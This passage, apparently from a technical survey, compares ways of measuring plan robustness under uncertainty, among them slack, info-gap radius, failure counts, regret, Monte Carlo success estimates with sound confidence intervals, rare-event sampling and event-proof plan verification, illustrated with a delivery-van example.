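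The important objection to a radius is that it only describes the neighbourhood of the estimate. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) calls it "utterly unsuitable" where the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and no likelihoods are available. Ben-Haim recommends it for almost exactly these conditions.

Ben-Haim replies that the nested sets usually grow without limit, so the analysis is not confined to one small region. It also does not assume that the estimate is correct, because its purpose is to find how wrong the estimate can be before the decision stops giving acceptable results.

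The reply is right about the sets, but the calculation stops at the first failure. Suppose two pumps are meant to run at 1,000 revolutions per minute. The first shakes apart between 1,100 and 1,150 and is safe at every other speed. The second fails at every speed above 1,200. Their radii are 100 and 200, so the second pump looks better, and it is better if the estimate of 1,000 is off by no more than 200. But if the true speed could be anything up to 3,000, the first pump is much safer. Enlarging the sets will not show this, because the failure at 1,100 already fixes the first pump's radius at 100.

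This gap in the analysis does no harm in the van's case, since every delay longer than the slack makes the van late. The poor estimate can still cause harm. If the map is wrong and the ring road really takes 65 minutes, its 20 minutes of slack were calculated from the wrong travel time. The radius shows that an error of 25 minutes would make the van late, but not whether such an error is plausible. Ben-Haim accepts that how much robustness is enough remains a value judgment.

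Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, reviewed how ecologists had used the method. They objected to the dependence on the first estimate, the local analysis, arbitrary choices in how the sets grow, and ad hoc appeals to what is plausible. They found that the applications dealt almost exclusively with uncertain parameters and usually left out errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, left info-gap out of their comparison of measures for long-term planning, partly because it widens the uncertainty in every factor at the same rate. The 12.5-minute radius for loading and driving has this flaw if loading times hardly vary.

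A larger radius sometimes means a higher chance of success. Ben-Haim describes "proxy theorems", which prove that, under particular conditions, any change to a decision that raises its robustness also raises its success probability. This relationship holds for the van's routes when the scale is in standard deviations, but not when it is in minutes. Even where a theorem applies, the success probability remains unknown and may be very small. Ben-Haim wrote in a 1994 paper, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), that the radius "has no connotation of likelihood."

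### Counting failures and repairs

Some deviations have no size. A van breaks down or it doesn't. For these, the natural measure is the number of failures the plan survives:

*k*(π) = the largest *k* such that π reaches the goal whichever *k* or fewer of the listed items fail.

Counting the failures a plan can survive requires only a list of things that can fail, and engineers like the count because they can translate it directly into a number of spares. But it treats all the items as equally fragile, so a plan with a higher count can be less likely to succeed. Suppose a plan uses ten vans and survives any one breakdown. If each van has a 10 percent chance of breaking down, and breakdowns are independent, the plan succeeds 73.6 percent of the time. A plan that uses two vans and can't survive any breakdowns succeeds 98 percent of the time if each van's chance of breaking down is 1 percent.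 The count also ignores shared causes, which can make several items fail together.

Recovering from a failure often requires changing the plan, and the size of the change matters. *Supermodels and Robustness* (Ginsberg, Parkes and Roy, 1998) defines robustness in a way that limits this change. In logic, a model is an assignment of true or false to every variable that satisfies all the rules. A planner can write a plan as a model, with variables such as "van 1 goes to the clinic". A model is an (*a*, *b*)-supermodel if, after any change to at most *a* variables, changing at most *b* others produces a model again.

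Suppose exactly one of two vans must go to the clinic, and van 2 can go only if a second driver has come in to work. One plan sends van 1 and leaves the second driver at home. If van 1 breaks down, the dispatcher has to make two changes, calling in the driver and sending van 2. No other single change takes more than two changes to repair, so the plan is a (1,2)-supermodel. A second plan also sends van 1 but has the second driver wait at the depot. The clinic gets the same service under both plans if nothing goes wrong. If van 1 breaks down under the second plan, the dispatcher only has to send van 2, and this plan is a (1,1)-supermodel.

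With *b* = 0, the definition requires a plan to survive any *a* changes without repair, which is the same as the failure count. Ginsberg and colleagues showed that finding supermodels is typically in the same complexity class as finding ordinary models. They also gave a general way to rewrite a set of rules so that any solution to the new set is a supermodel of the old one.

A repair to a plan must also leave the past unchanged. If van 1 breaks down at 9:30, the dispatcher can't repair the plan by loading van 2 at 8:45. In *Robust Solutions for Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh extended the related idea of "super solutions" to cover such restrictions, for example by requiring every repair to come later than the break.

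Counting changes assumes that they all cost the same. If calling in a driver costs £80 and redirecting a van costs £5, the dispatcher will do better to measure the cost of recovery directly:

*C*(π) = the highest value, over all listed deviations, of the cost of the cheapest repair that still reaches the goal.

If the probabilities of the deviations are known, an average over deviations can replace the highest value. The value need not be an amount of money. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) evaluates plans by how often they recover without replanning and by how many steps then remain to the goal. Both figures are necessary because a plan that rarely recovers may still need only a few steps when it does. Any measure of recovery also depends on which repairs the executor is allowed to make.

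### Worst-case regret

A plan's regret in a given scenario is the difference between its result and the best result any available plan would have had in that scenario. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret over all scenarios, and the minimax-regret rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.

Here are the van's travel times, in minutes, on three possible mornings, with fixed times for simplicity.

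| Morning | Ring road | Town route | Regret of ring road | Regret of town route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Bridge up for 30 minutes | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Street market in town | 40 | 65 | 0 | 25 |
| Worst of the three | 70 | 65 | 20 | 25 |

Maximin selects the town route, because its worst time is 65 minutes and the ring road's is 70. Minimax regret selects the ring road, because its largest regret is 20 minutes and the town route's is 25. The routes tie on the share of mornings when the van meets the deadline, which is two out of three for both.

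Regret suits decisions where doing too much is also a mistake. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city that must secure its water supply but doesn't want to pay for plants it never needs. Regret requires no probabilities, but the result depends on which alternatives are compared. Suppose a motorcycle courier could always deliver the box in 42 minutes. The ring road's worst regret rises to 28 minutes, because the courier would have been that much faster on the morning of the lifted bridge, while the town route's stays at 25. Adding the courier therefore switches the dispatcher's preference from the ring road to the town route, even if the courier later turns out to be too expensive to use.

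How often such reversals happen depends on the problem. McPhail and colleagues compared pairs of options under different measures in three case studies. For 72 ways of extending Adelaide's water supply, tested under 125 scenarios for climate and demand, maximin and minimax regret put only 46 percent of the pairs in the same order, about what chance would give. For 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy for flood protection, tested under 28 scenarios, the same two measures agreed on 98 percent. If one option beats another in every scenario, the choice of measure hardly matters, so this is worth checking first.

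When no option is best on every measure, a single score is likely to hide the trade-off. *How robust is a robust policy?* recommends using several measures and reporting the average result separately from the spread around it. For the van, "50 minutes, give or take 4" and "40 minutes, give or take 12" are more useful to the dispatcher than any single number calculated from them.

### Two routes and a road closure

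The ring road is more robust than the town route if we measure slack, but not if we measure success probability. It has ten more minutes of slack, but its travel times vary three times as much, so it is more likely to fail.

Now suppose a burst water main may close the town centre just as the van gets there. The closure would ruin the town plan. On the ring road, it would only add 15 minutes of diverted traffic, raising the average to 55 minutes and leaving a 66.2 percent chance of arriving on time. If the closure has probability *c*, the success probabilities are

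town route: 0.994 × (1 − *c*)

ring road: 0.952 × (1 − *c*) + 0.662 × *c*.

| Chance of closure | Town route | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 89.4% | 92.3% |

The lines cross at a closure chance of about 5.9 percent, so the dispatcher only needs to know whether the actual chance is above or below that. Fifty logged mornings without a closure would be reasonable evidence that it is below.

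Counting the closures each route can survive favors the ring road, whatever the chance of a closure. With otherwise normal traffic, the ring road survives one closure, with arrival at 9:55, while the town route survives none. Tolerance for lateness matters even more. At a 5 percent chance of closure, the town route is slightly ahead if the clinic closes its fridge at 10:00 sharp. If the clinic will wait ten minutes, the ring road succeeds 98.9 percent of the time and the town route 95 percent, because most failures on the ring road are short delays, while on the town route most are boxes that never arrive.

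These figures also depend on the normal distribution, which makes a drive 20 minutes faster than average as likely as one 20 minutes slower. Real travel times are rarely this symmetric, and a longer tail of late arrivals could change the ring road's 95.2 percent more than the town route's 99.4 percent. The dispatcher should decide what counts as failure before refining these estimates, since the ten-minute tolerance changed the choice of route without any new data.

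| Decision | Measure | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a routine delivery meet a promised on-time rate? | Success probability | Frequencies, and how deviations go together | How bad the failures are |
| What delivery window should the clinic agree to? | Success within a tolerance | The same, plus a distance from the goal | Differences between misses at the same distance |
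| Where in a schedule should spare time go? | Slack | Planned times and a deadline | Where delays are likely |
| Which plan can stand the largest error, when nobody knows the odds? | Robustness radius | A fair estimate and a scale that suits every plan | Likelihood, and anything beyond the nearest failure |
| How many spare vans or robots are necessary? | Number of failures survived | A list of what can fail | How likely failures are, and shared causes |
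| How many staff should stand by for repairs? | Cost of recovery | Permitted repairs and their costs | How often repairs are necessary, unless it is an average |
| Which plan avoids both a shortage and a costly excess? | Worst-case regret | Scenarios and a full list of alternatives | How likely each scenario is |

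## Estimating the chance of success by simulation

A formula gave the success probabilities of the van's two routes because each route had a single travel time with a known distribution. Most plans involve many uncertain quantities that affect one another, and no such formula is available. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation: running the plan many times in a computer model, each time with randomly drawn deviations, and counting how often it reaches the goal.

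### A thousand simulated mornings

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain quantity in the deviation model.
2. Run the plan under those values, including any adjustments the executor may make.
3. Record the outcome, the drawn values and the distance between the final state and the goal.
4. Repeat with fresh draws.
5. Report the share of successes, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

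Suppose that, in the ring-road plan with a driver who may wait at the bridge, each of the three delays is independent and equally likely to have any length in its range. The first run might have delays of 3.1 minutes for loading, 7.4 for traffic and 8.2 at the bridge, for a total of 18.7 minutes. The van then arrives just before 9:59, so the run counts as a success. If 974 of 1,000 runs succeed, the estimate is 97.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 96.2 to 98.2 percent. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the planner's map is wrong, more runs will narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

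Step 3 requires more than a pass or fail result because the drawn values show under which conditions a plan fails. Percassi and colleagues sort the possible starting states by outcome into a validity region, an executability region (where the plan runs to the end but misses the goal) and a failure region. Plotting each run at its drawn values gives a rough map of these regions.

Their maps for the car show why the slow plan was more robust than the fast one. The slow plan largely avoids the speeds at which drag acts, so it succeeds over a wide range of drag values as long as the strength of acceleration is close to what the planner assumed. An error in either quantity can make the fast plan fail. Measuring the drag more accurately could therefore help the fast plan but would hardly change the slow plan's chance of success.

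Percassi and colleagues call a task execution-invariant if, for some set of relevant quantities, no executable plan has a failure region when those quantities vary. The car, robot arm and traffic signal tasks all qualify. Every run of such a task has a final state, so the tester can measure how far that state is from the goal. If the van's driver is not allowed to wait, a raised bridge stops the plan halfway. The tester can still count successes, but has to decide what distance to assign to the runs that stopped early.

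### How many runs are enough

After *N* runs with *S* successes, Percassi and colleagues describe what the tester now knows with a Beta distribution whose two parameters are *S* + 1 and *N* − *S* + 1. This is a curve over all possible success probabilities, and it is highest at the values that fit the results best. It starts from a "uniform prior", the assumption that before any runs every success probability was equally believable. The 95 percent interval goes from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the curve. If every run succeeded, the interval extends up to 100 percent and starts at the 5th percentile, which has a simple form:

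lower end = 0.05^(1/(*N* + 1)).

| Runs, all successful | Lower end of the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.7% |
| 100 | 97.1% |
| 300 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a plan that fails one time in 35. As a rule of thumb, *N* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*N*.

The formula above also applies to published results with no failures. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a control method for robots that maintain a base on the Moon. The robot may act on unverified assumptions if it can undo the action, but must check every precondition before doing anything irreversible, such as pulling a module out of a live power unit. In 21,000 simulated trials, the robot never took a hazardous action under this method, but did so in 7 percent of them under a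 rival rule that lets it act on its assumptions. The formula puts the method's hazard rate below about 1 in 7,000 for these trials, but only below about 5 percent for the 58 clean runs with the complete robot software.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the hazard rate is zero if the robot's measurements are correct, as they were in all 21,000 trials. The trials are therefore better read as a check that the program behaves as proved, and they don't bound the hazard rate of a robot with a faulty sensor.

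For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an interval with a lower end of 83.2 percent, while the table gives 86.7 percent. Most of the difference arises because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allots half of the permitted 5 percent error to the upper end, even though no success rate can exceed 100 percent.

A more serious problem is that some intervals miss the true value more often than they should. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, argue that a 95 percent interval should contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time at every possible success rate, not just on average over all of them. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is probably the worst in this respect. If all 100 simulated runs succeed, its standard error is zero,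 so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent.

The Beta interval is far better but also falls short of this standard. If a plan's true success rate is just under 97.1 percent, about 8 percent of 100-run experiments will produce an interval that excludes it. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 that guarantees at least the stated coverage whatever the true rate. It requires at most 9,701 runs to estimate a success rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The Okamoto bound, which several simulation tools use, gives the same guarantee but requires 18,445 runs.

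### Traffic signals and a robot arm

Percassi and colleagues use bisection to find the smallest tolerance that meets a target success rate. This works because widening the tolerance can never lower the success rate. For the ring road with normally distributed travel times and a target of 99 percent, the search might start between 0 and 16 minutes. A tolerance of 8 minutes gives 99.0 percent, which is enough, so the answer is at most 8. Four minutes gives 97.7 percent, 6 gives 98.5 and 7 gives 98.8, so the answer lies between 7 and 8. A tester who has recorded the distance from the goal in every run can sort the distances instead of searching. The smallest tolerance that covers 990 of 1,000 runs is the 990th smallest distance.

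Percassi and colleagues tried this on traffic signals along a main road in Yorkshire, England. The uncertain quantities were the number of vehicles on each stretch of road at the start and the proportions turning each way at the junctions. They took 90 scenarios from sensor records of the weekday morning rush between 26 January and 15 February 2022, made plans for ten of those days, and ran each plan on all 90 scenarios. The success rate varied considerably from one day's plan to another's, but which of two search methods produced the plan usually made little difference. Yesterday's plan may therefore be a much better or worse choice for tomorrow than last week's, even though each was valid for its own morning.

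The study also estimated the tolerance each plan needed to succeed 90 percent of the time. A tolerance of about 5 percent on the normalised scale was usually enough when judged by the observed share of successes, but the plans needed about 20 percent when judged by the lower end of the interval. Much of this gap comes from the small number of scenarios. The observed share reaches 90 percent when 81 of the 90 scenarios fall within the tolerance, but the lower end reaches it only at 87, so the tolerance has to cover six more of the worst scenarios.

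Even the cautious figure may be too optimistic. The period contains only 15 weekdays, so the 90 scenarios cannot all come from different mornings. If scenarios from the same morning resemble one another, the 90 together carry less information than 90 independent ones would, and the intervals should be wider. *Physical AI* warns of the same problem in robot trials that share a setup or an operator.

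In the robot-arm study, a two-armed Baxter robot had to bend a jointed object with five links into a required shape. Ten angles described the object's starting pose. Percassi and colleagues produced 1,000 poses by adding a random error to each angle, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and ran ten plans on all of them. Here the cautious and observed figures for the required tolerance were nearly the same, as expected with so large a sample. The lower end of the interval reaches 90 percent at about 919 successes, while the observed share reaches it at 900.

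The paper describes the arm plans as tending "to be robust", but its own chart contradicts this. The chart's success-rate scale stops near 30 percent, so every plan failed on roughly two-thirds of the poses or more. Percassi and colleagues write in their conference slides that the plans are "generally not robust", which fits the chart. The rates are probably low because the goal consists of five thresholds, such as an angle that must exceed 40.1 degrees. A plan that turns each link just past its threshold has almost no margin for a 15-degree error. If it met each threshold half the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only about 3 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the errors without modelling any physical system, so these rates are weak evidence of how a real Baxter would perform.

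### Stopping when the answer is clear

Often the tester only needs to decide whether the plan is good enough, not estimate its chance of success. In a sequential test, the tester checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they justify a decision. Younes and Musliner, in *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling*, use a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. In their example, an unmanned aircraft must take evasive action when radar detects it, and the plan is acceptable if it fails no more than 5 percent of the time.

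No finite number of runs can reliably tell 4.99 percent from 5.01, so the tester also names a margin within which either decision will do. Here it is one percentage point each way. The test compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of θ₀ = 4 percent and one of θ₁ = 6 percent. After *n* runs with *f* failures, the score is

*f* × ln(θ₁/θ₀) + (*n* − *f*) × ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)).

Each failure adds 0.405 to the score and each success subtracts 0.021. If the tester tolerates a 5 percent risk of either mistake, the test accepts the plan when the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the score rises to +2.94. A plan with no failures passes after 140 runs, and each failure adds about 20 runs to that number. Younes and Musliner's plan failed three times and passed after 201 runs. The test would have rejected it if eight of the first 22 runs had failed.

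A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 1,270 runs. The sequential test saves the most runs when a plan is clearly good or clearly bad. If the true failure rate is close to 5 percent, it takes about 1,000 runs on average, and sometimes far more. Wald suggested limiting the number of runs and, if the test reaches that limit, choosing the decision whose boundary is nearer. A limit of three times the largest average number of runs has almost no effect on the error rates.

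The boundaries have to come from a method designed for checking the results repeatedly. A tester who recalculates an ordinary interval after every run, and stops when it looks good, will be wrong more often than the stated 5 percent. Restarting the test and reporting only the best attempt also raises the error rate. A plan with a true success rate of 95 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the tester makes ten attempts of 59 runs each, the chance that at least one has no failures is 39 percent.

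This mistake is common even in software written by specialists. Budde and colleagues surveyed tools for statistical model checking, which verifies systems by simulating them. Only two of the ten tools that choose their own number of runs used a provably sound method for probabilities. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that stopping at a badly chosen moment can yield an interval that is certain to exclude the true value. They instead use confidence sequences, which give an interval after each run. The intervals have a 95 percent chance of all containing the true value, so the tester may stop at any time for any reason. A simpler remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and look at the interval only after they are finished.

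### Running two plans on the same mornings

Choosing between two plans usually takes more runs than approving one. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 independent trials of each candidate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent.

Running both plans under the same sampled deviations can reduce this number. Suppose plan A fails on 60 of 1,000 mornings and plan B on 80. If the two sets of mornings are unrelated, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 13 between equally good plans. Now suppose both plans were run on the same 1,000 mornings and both failed on 55 of them. Those 55 mornings do not help to choose between the plans. Only A failed on 5 other mornings, and only B failed on 25. Equally good plans would split these 30 mornings that unevenly only about one time in 3,000. McNemar's test,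 which *Physical AI* recommends for matched trials, compares the plans using only the mornings when exactly one plan fails.

To test both plans on the same simulated mornings, the tester has to draw every quantity that could affect either plan before running either one. For the van, this means drawing the traffic in town even when simulating the ring road. The method helps most when the same deviations affect both plans, as they would with two schedules for the same robots. It doesn't help if one plan fails when the bridge is up and the other fails when the town centre is closed, because they then almost never fail on the same morning.

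The tester can also compare two plans to find the better one without estimating either success rate. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011) extends Wald's test to do this. In its example, two people compete to hammer in three nails with one shared hammer. Both have a best possible time of 59 seconds and a worst of 150, so comparing their ranges doesn't show who is faster. With random working times in between, one wins 59 percent of the contests.

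Stopping early matters most when every run takes a person's time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers comparing two robot controllers on real hardware can often run only 10 to 60 trials of each. Their sequential test for successes and failures needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to partial credit, so that a robot that completes 90 percent of a task scores more than one that never moves. The test works like a series of bets in which the tester starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on the new controller before each pair of trials. The money grows if the new controller scores higher and shrinks if it scores lower. If the new controller is no better, the money has at most a 5 percent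 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the tester can stop at 20 units and declare the new controller better. This took up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard tests of fixed size. Like *B*-robustness, though, the test depends on a sensible scale for partial success. For example, distance covered is a poor measure of success for a van whose vaccine has spoiled.

### Failures too rare to sample

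Plain simulation becomes very slow when failures are rare. If a plan fails with probability *p*, the relative variance of the estimate after *N* runs is (1 − *p*)/(*pN*) (*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, 2026). Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate therefore takes about 100/*p* runs, or 100,000 for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 100 million for one in a million.

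Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then weights each one to correct for this. If the altered simulation draws a deviation *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and the real probability is *p*(*x*), each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. Suppose the lifting bridge jams on one morning in 1,000, and the van is never late otherwise. The tester simulates 1,000 mornings with the bridge jammed on half of them, and the van is late on 200. Each of those counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. The total is 0.4 failures in 1,000 runs, or one in 2,500. A plain simulation of the same size would most likely have produced no failures.

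Importance sampling works well only if the tester knows which deviations to make more common. If another cause of failure becomes rarer in the altered simulation, the runs may miss it, or one run with a very large weight may dominate the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a version whose error bound holds for a finite number of runs.

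Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities and starts extra runs from states that are closer to failure. Suppose the van is late once it has lost more than 20 minutes. The tester simulates 1,000 trips, saves the state of each one that falls 5 minutes behind, and starts 1,000 new runs from those states. The new runs that fall 10 minutes behind provide the starting states for the next round, and the process repeats up to 20 minutes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) shows how to multiply the shares of runs that pass each level to estimate the probability of failure. If a tenth of the runs pass each of four levels, the estimate is one in 10,000. This takes 4,000 runs, most of which cover only part of the trip.

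Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, explain that with too few levels most runs end before reaching the next one, while too many waste computing time. They study systems in which closeness to failure depends on timers as well as on which parts have broken. Splitting also requires failures that build up in stages, so it doesn't suit a bridge that collapses without warning, where there is no intermediate level at which to save the run.

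Sometimes the aim is only to find failures, whatever their probability. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added random errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain simulations, but by the formula for clean runs, the crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670.

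They then tried two directed searches. Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose errors that cause a crash, rewarding it for choosing likely ones. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, uses it to produce new ones, and repeats. After 1,000 training runs each, the first method produced crashes in 94.6 percent of 300 further runs and the second in 3.1 percent. Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash on the road, because both searches chose errors to cause crashes. Although the stress test produced more crashes, they were variations on a similar one, while the generative model's crashes were more varied and more likely. Warner and colleagues judged that four of the generative model's nine crashes were physically unavoidable by the end, and attributed the other five to the planner.

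### Calculating instead of sampling

Some plans do not need simulation. The ring-road plan from the start of this section fails only if its three delays total more than 20 minutes, that is, if they fall less than 4 minutes short of their combined maximum of 24. If the delays are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from zero up to its maximum of 5, 9 or 10 minutes, the chance of failure is (4³/6)/(5 × 9 × 10), or 2.4 percent. The exact success probability is 97.6 percent, which is close to the 97.4 percent from the hypothetical 1,000 runs and needs no confidence interval.

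Fritz and McIlraith automate this kind of shortcut. Their method works back from the goal to a condition on the starting state, as in the example of the drifting price. If that condition compares one normally distributed quantity with a fixed number, standard software can compute the probability directly. The method multiplies the probabilities of independent parts. If some uncertain quantities still depend on each other, it samples only those quantities instead of simulating the whole plan.

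They also built a planner on this method. It extends the partial plan that is most likely to be executable, one action at a time. Adding an action can never raise that likelihood, so the planner can stop once it has a complete plan at least as likely to succeed as the best remaining partial plan is to be executable. That complete plan is the most robust one available, apart from any sampling error. When planning shopping trips with uncertain prices and driving times, the planner used far less time and memory than a version that tracked sets of possible states. Fritz and McIlraith describe the reduction as exponential.

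That comparison was against a particularly computationally demanding form of sampling. It drew several values for each uncertain quantity and kept a separate state for each, so the number of states could multiply with every uncertain action. Ten values for each of six quantities would give a million states. The simulations described earlier draw one value per quantity in each run, and their precision depends on the number of runs, not the number of quantities. For a single finished plan, 10,000 such runs may be quicker than working out the formula. The formula has a clearer advantage when a planner must score thousands of candidate plans, or when failures are too rare for plain simulation to find.

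## Proving that a plan survives every listed event

Simulation needs a probability for every deviation. If the dispatcher has only a list of possible events, they can't estimate the plan's probability of success, but they may be able to prove that no combination of those events can make it fail. The proof holds however often the events occur, but it doesn't cover events missing from the list.

### When a plan is event-proof

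A plan is event-proof if no sequence of exogenous events can block any of its actions or leave the goal unmet at the end. Chrpa and Karpas, who call such plans robust, describe an event like an action, with a precondition and an effect. Any number of events may happen before the first action, between two actions or after the last. The model doesn't include durations, so it has to allow for events of any speed. For example, a ship might stay where it is or move five times while an underwater vehicle crosses one cell of a map.

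For a plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the definition uses sets of possible states:

*S*₀ = every state that events can produce from the starting state, including that state itself

*S*ᵢ = every state that can follow when *a*ᵢ happens in some state of *S*ᵢ₋₁ and any events come after it.

The plan is event-proof if the precondition of each *a*ᵢ holds in every state of *S*ᵢ₋₁ and the goal holds in every state of *S*ₙ.

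Suppose the only event on the van's list is the lifting bridge going up or down. After the van drives to the bridge, the bridge is up in some of the possible states, so the ring-road plan is not event-proof. The town plan is event-proof because none of its actions needs that bridge.

To prove that a plan is event-proof, it is enough to know which facts can be changed by events. A plan that works when no events occur is event-proof exactly when no action, and no part of the goal, depends on a fact that events might have changed by then. An unreliable fact usually stays unreliable, because only an action that sets it regardless of its current value can make it reliable again. For example, wind may swing the van's rear door while the crew is loading. Latching the door works whether it is open or shut, and if wind can't open a latched door, later actions can rely on the door being shut.

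### Searching for sabotage

The sets of possible states can be far too large to list. Ten ships with six possible positions each give about 60 million combinations. Chrpa and Karpas instead search for a single sequence of events that makes the plan fail, and they treat this search as a separate planning problem.

The planning program now plays the opponent and searches for a sequence that makes the plan fail. It may use any event whose precondition holds, but it must keep the original plan's actions in order. The plan fails if the next action is impossible or if the goal is false after the last action. If the program finds such a sequence, the dispatcher can see how the plan fails. If it proves that none exists, the plan is event-proof.

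In Chrpa and Karpas's example, an underwater vehicle has to travel along a row of four cells and collect a sample in the last one. The plan is to move from cell 1 through to cell 4 and collect the sample. The vehicle can enter only a free cell, and a ship next to cell 3 can move into that cell. The search finds a short sabotage in which the ship moves into cell 3 after the vehicle reaches cell 2, making the vehicle's next move impossible. In the same test setting, a ship that moves into the vehicle's cell destroys the vehicle. Replanning would then be too late, which is the main reason to want a guarantee beforehand.

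Deciding whether a plan is event-proof is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A method that is fast on every task is therefore unlikely. But the result does not prove that the check must take exponential time, and particular tasks may be easy.

In practice, proving that a plan survives tends to be harder than showing that it can fail, because the proof must rule out every way the listed events could make it fail. Most planning programs are also better at finding plans than at proving that none exists. Chrpa and Karpas count nine international competitions for finding plans and one for proving that none exists.

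### A faster check that can miss good plans

Their second method avoids the search by keeping a collection of facts that might be true. Events can add facts to the collection but never remove any, a common simplification in planning called delete relaxation. In the example, the collection starts with "cell 3 is free", and the ship's possible move adds "cell 3 is not free". The vehicle can move into cell 3 only if the cell is free, but the collection now contains both facts, so the method can't certify the plan.

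Any plan the method certifies is event-proof. Ignoring removals can only make more events look possible, so the collection includes everything that events could bring about. If it contains only one value for a fact that an action needs, no sequence of events can have changed that fact. The plan's own actions do replace old facts, which is safe because an action that happens always has its stated effects. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the task.

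A failure to certify a plan is much weaker evidence than a certification. Suppose the ship has fuel for only two moves. The vehicle can safely cross the ship's path at any cell more than two moves from the ship. But the relaxed check never removes the fact that the tank is full, so the ship appears able to sail forever, and the check rejects a good plan.

Chrpa and Karpas tried both checks on 18 tasks, six in each of three settings. In two, underwater vehicles collect samples near ships, and in one of these they can also dive. In the third, two-handed robots carry items between rooms, and a fragile item may break if a robot carries it with something else. LAMA, an established planning program, made one plan for each task without accounting for any events.

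Only 8 of the 18 plans were event-proof. Five of these were in the setting without diving, mostly because the ships kept to the middle of the map and each vehicle happened to collect the samples on its own side. Where diving was possible, only one of the six plans passed, because nothing in the problem given to LAMA favored sending the vehicle underneath the ships. Checking plans made this way works well only when the most efficient route already avoids the hazards.

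The two checks agreed on all 18 plans, and each took under 0.3 seconds, including the time to make the plan. This agreement is weak evidence that the relaxed check rarely misses good plans, because the full check confirmed plans only by the easiest kind of proof, showing that the opponent's goal was unreachable. The tasks also had no features like limited fuel.

### Making event-proof plans

A program can also use the relaxed check to generate plans. It starts from the initial state and adds one action at a time, accepting only actions whose preconditions pass the check. This took from 0.03 to 863 seconds on the same 18 tasks, which Chrpa and Karpas had designed to have event-proof solutions. The time rose steeply with plan length and the number of choices at each step. With two vehicles on the map, an 8-action plan took 0.05 seconds and a 30-action plan took over 14 minutes.

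For the ten tasks where LAMA's plan had failed the check, the event-proof plan was only two to four actions longer. In theory, event-proof plans could be far longer, because the only proven upper limit on the length of the shortest one is doubly exponential in the size of the task. Chrpa and Karpas expect further work to lower this limit.

Because the generator relies on the relaxed check, it can report that no event-proof plan exists when one does. Chrpa and Karpas tested this in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (2026) by adding six tasks with limited fuel and six in which someone has to cross a grid without being bitten by dogs on leashes. The relaxed generator found no plan for any of the twelve, although nine of them have an event-proof plan.

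Their new methods make no such mistakes. After each action, the slower version runs a sabotage search for every fact that events might have changed. The faster version first applies two quick tests, then runs a full search only for the facts still in doubt. The relaxed check finds facts that events certainly can't change, and the second test finds facts that they certainly can. On the hardest robot task, the slower version ran more than 30,000 searches and took 805 seconds, while the faster one needed no searches and took 5 seconds.

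The faster version solved the limited-fuel and leash tasks in at most 193 seconds. It was also faster than the relaxed generator on most of the harder original tasks, so in these tests a correct answer did not always take longer. With a suitable search method, its plans are also optimal among those that survive every listed event.

### Surviving up to *k* failures

An event-proof plan has to withstand any number of events. This requirement is too strong when the deviations are failures of the plan's own actions, since no sequence of actions reaches the clinic if every attempt to start the van fails. A weaker guarantee is that the goal remains reachable if at most *k* actions fail.

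Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, give the example of a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both. In their model, each action has one intended effect and may have several failure effects. The executor sees each failure and responds to it, so the plan's instructions depend on what has gone wrong so far.

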